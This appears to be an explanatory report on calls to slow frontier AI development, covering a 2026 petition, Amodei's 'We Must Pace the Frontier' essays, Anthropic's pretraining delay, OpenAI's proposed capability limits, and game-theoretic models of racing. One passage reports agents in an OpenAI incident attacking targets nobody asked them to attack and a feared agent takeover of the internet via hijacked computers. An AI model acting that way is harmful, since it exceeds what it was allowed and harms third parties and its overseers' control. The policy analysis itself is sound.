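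That summer, employees of the leading AI companies also signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reports more than 1,300 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

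The petition's signatories ask for the means to slow down, but they don't yet ask any company to do so. According to Axios, they acknowledge that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any laboratory from easing off alone. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had quoted OpenAI's similar view that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab."

Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about national regulation, though less so than about international agreements. Regulation could slow all the companies in a country together, and solving such coordination problems is part of a government's job. Slowing several countries is harder because no world government exists to enforce an agreement, and creating one could concentrate power dangerously. A company that restrains itself creates less of that danger, but it can't make other companies or countries slow down.

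### Which game the developers are playing

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. A developer in this position would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, so only an enforceable agreement or something like it could help.

Carlsmith doubts that AI development has to be like this. In his stag hunt, described earlier, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if one's own country wins the race, 60 percent if the competitor does and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose a country cares only about avoiding extinction and is sure to win if it rushes. If q is the chance that the competitor holds back, holding back carries a risk of 10q + 60(1 − q) percent, compared with 50 percent for rushing. It should therefore hold back if q is more than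 20 percent.

If the country also cares who shapes the future, it needs more confidence that the competitor will hold back. Suppose it values survival under its own leadership at 100, survival under the competitor's at 60, and the shared future that follows if neither rushes at 80. Rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Holding back is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 if the competitor does the same and 0.4 × 60 = 24 if it doesn't, so the country should hold back only if q, the probability that the competitor holds back, is more than about 54 percent. If the country cared enough about leading, it would rush even when the competitor was certain to hold back, and the game would no longer be a stag hunt.

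The companies' statements fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, since Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did. But such a statement is easy to make, and a company that meant to race would have reason to make it too. Carlsmith also notes that some developers may not believe in the danger at all. Neither game describes those developers, because they would rush whatever others did and would not want everyone to slow down.

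### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One reason was that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that the agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

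Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. He says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

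In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He still calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great.

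Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to areas such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei said he would postpone pretraining further if needed, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

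Amodei expects Anthropic's good practices to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But Amodei heads the company that benefits from this claim, and the claim concerns practices that rivals can adopt without falling behind. A rival that copied a delay would give up some of its position in the race.

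Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the faster race. He adds that, according to Amodei himself, a company can set an example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down without losing all its influence, which weakens the argument that a lone pause would only change who leads.

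### How much time the delay buys

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead measured how long the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and its median estimate was only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

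The estimate comes from the group's quantitative model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The forecasters ask how much later a given capability would arrive under a particular policy. They assume Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company keeps finding improvements it can use once pretraining begins. They think the model slightly underestimates the delay.

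The same group expects more from waiting periods like the one Anthropic is trying.

| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians are very uncertain, and the figures in the second row assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A waiting period has a larger effect than a single postponement because it slows the process by which each model helps to build the next. Amodei proposed the 60- to 90-day wait as legislation, so it would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

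The two assessments of the six-week delay conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei compares its length with the gaps between companies, while Lifland asks how much later dangerous systems will exist. If the delay hardly slows Anthropic's own progress, it also hardly affects Anthropic's place in the race, so rivals have little reason to change their speed in response. The estimate also doesn't measure what Amodei says the delay is for, since six weeks could make the next model much harder to steal without changing when anyone builds a dangerous one.

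Some readers suspect that the delay is not a real sacrifice. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick, now that Amodei has made the claim so publicly.

### A pause as a signal

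The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause because its forecasters believe that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so even if the United States used its whole lead for safety work, it would have far less time than the forecasters think it needs.

They recommend pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to "signal seriousness to China," and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race regardless, they would turn to what they call Plan B, which is to resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China while the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

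Plan B resembles the advice that follows from the earlier model of a developer whose rival refuses to wait. Even if the other side refuses, the forecasters would keep as much of the slowdown as the race allows. They also put the pause before the negotiations, partly because they hope to influence China's response.

Carlsmith gives a reason to think that one developer's restraint could lead rivals to hold back too. In a stag hunt, a credible sign of willingness to hold back makes cooperation more likely. A developer might also drop out of the race partly to reduce the pressure on the others.

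The sign is less credible if a developer unwilling to hold back would be likely to send it too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer would hold back. If a willing developer would announce a delay 60 percent of the time and an unwilling one 20 percent of the time, the announcement should raise the rival's estimate to 56 percent, just above the 54 percent needed to change the country's decision in the second version of the stag hunt. But if an unwilling developer would make the same announcement half the time, because the delay suited its schedule or made it look responsible, the estimate rises only to 34 percent.

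Whether Anthropic's delay was convenient affects its value as a signal, even if the delay makes the next model safer. Moving 100 people away from capabilities work is probably a better signal than postponing a date, because the company gives something up every week and outsiders with employee-like access could check it. Chinese developers might not give much weight to a promise that only American evaluators had checked.

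### More care or less

A pause can affect rivals through their beliefs about the other side, but it also changes their position in the race. A small model with invented numbers shows how this change can make them either more or less dangerous.

A rival wants to win the race without causing a disaster. Its system has a 30 percent risk of causing one, and the rival can spend up to three months on extra safety work, each of which lowers the risk by 10 points. It has a 50 percent chance of winning if it finishes at the same time as the first developer, plus or minus 5 points for each month that it finishes earlier or later. If the rival starts g months ahead and spends m months on safety, its chance of winning safely is:

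(0.5 + 0.05g − 0.05m)(0.7 + 0.1m)

Within those limits, this is highest when m = 1.5 + 0.5g, so the rival spends half of any extra head start on safety. A pause by the first developer adds to g.

| Rival's head start | Extra safety work | Risk from the rival's system | Chance of winning safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 months | None | 30% | 24.5% |
| −1 month | 1 month | 20% | 32% |
| 0 | 1.5 months | 15% | 36% |
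| 2 months | 2.5 months | 5% | 45% |

If the two developers start level and the first pauses for two months, the risk from the rival's system falls from 15 to 5 percent. In this hopeful case, the rival takes more care because it no longer fears losing.

Now suppose that competing is expensive, so the rival competes only if its chance of winning safely is at least 30 percent. A rival that is three months behind stays out. If the leader pauses for one month, the rival's chance is about 28 percent, and it still stays out. If the leader pauses for two months, the rival is only one month behind and joins the race with a system that has a 20 percent risk of causing a disaster. This resembles Anthropic's worry that less cautious developers will catch up, and the fear Axios reports among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

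Both cases assume that the rival knows how dangerous its system is and cares about avoiding a disaster. A rival that thought its system was already safe would spend none of its head start on safety, and a pause would only make it more likely to win. Because the same pause could reassure one rival and draw another into the race, a developer needs to know how far behind its rivals are, whether they would otherwise keep competing, and how seriously they take the risk before it can predict how they will respond.

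### Two announcements on one day

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

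OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, called for restraint within hours of Anthropic holding back, but it would quite likely have proposed something similar that autumn even if Anthropic had kept to its schedule. Eight days before that call, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked rival laboratories to agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies.

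The dates fit other explanations equally well. Pachocki's essay might have encouraged Amodei to announce the delay, or both companies might have been reacting to the summer's accidents and to growing political pressure for new restrictions. The companies had also published close together in June, but OpenAI's statement about the pace of AI came out the day before Anthropic's call for a joint pause, so it can't have been a reply to that call.

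OpenAI's own pause in the summer is also hard to interpret. Amodei called for slower progress within weeks of it, but his two reasons were faster AI progress and the accident that led to the pause, not the pause itself. A rival can learn from an accident whether or not the company responsible stops training.

A company can also propose limits without slowing down or taking more care. When Pachocki asked for common limits, he did not say where the first one should be or when it should take effect. Showing that Anthropic's delay had changed OpenAI's conduct would require a record of what OpenAI planned before it learned of the delay, such as a date for its next training run or a budget for safety testing, and evidence that the plan then changed. Internal messages that gave the delay as the reason would help a great deal. Comparing companies would too, because if the delay was the cause, Anthropic's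 closest competitors should react more than companies that hardly compete with it, whereas an accident or a new law might affect them all.

Similar evidence could reveal harm, such as a rival bringing forward a training run, cutting its testing or buying extra computing power after learning that Anthropic had fallen behind schedule. Outside evaluators could look for such changes if rivals gave them employee-like access. OpenAI has also begun publishing its models' perplexity scores. A change in how fast those scores improve could be a clue, although it could have many causes unrelated to Anthropic.

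The end of Anthropic's delay is another chance to check why a rival slowed down. A rival that had postponed training because of the delay would have reason to resume once Anthropic did, while one that had slowed down to fix its own safety problems would wait until it had fixed them.
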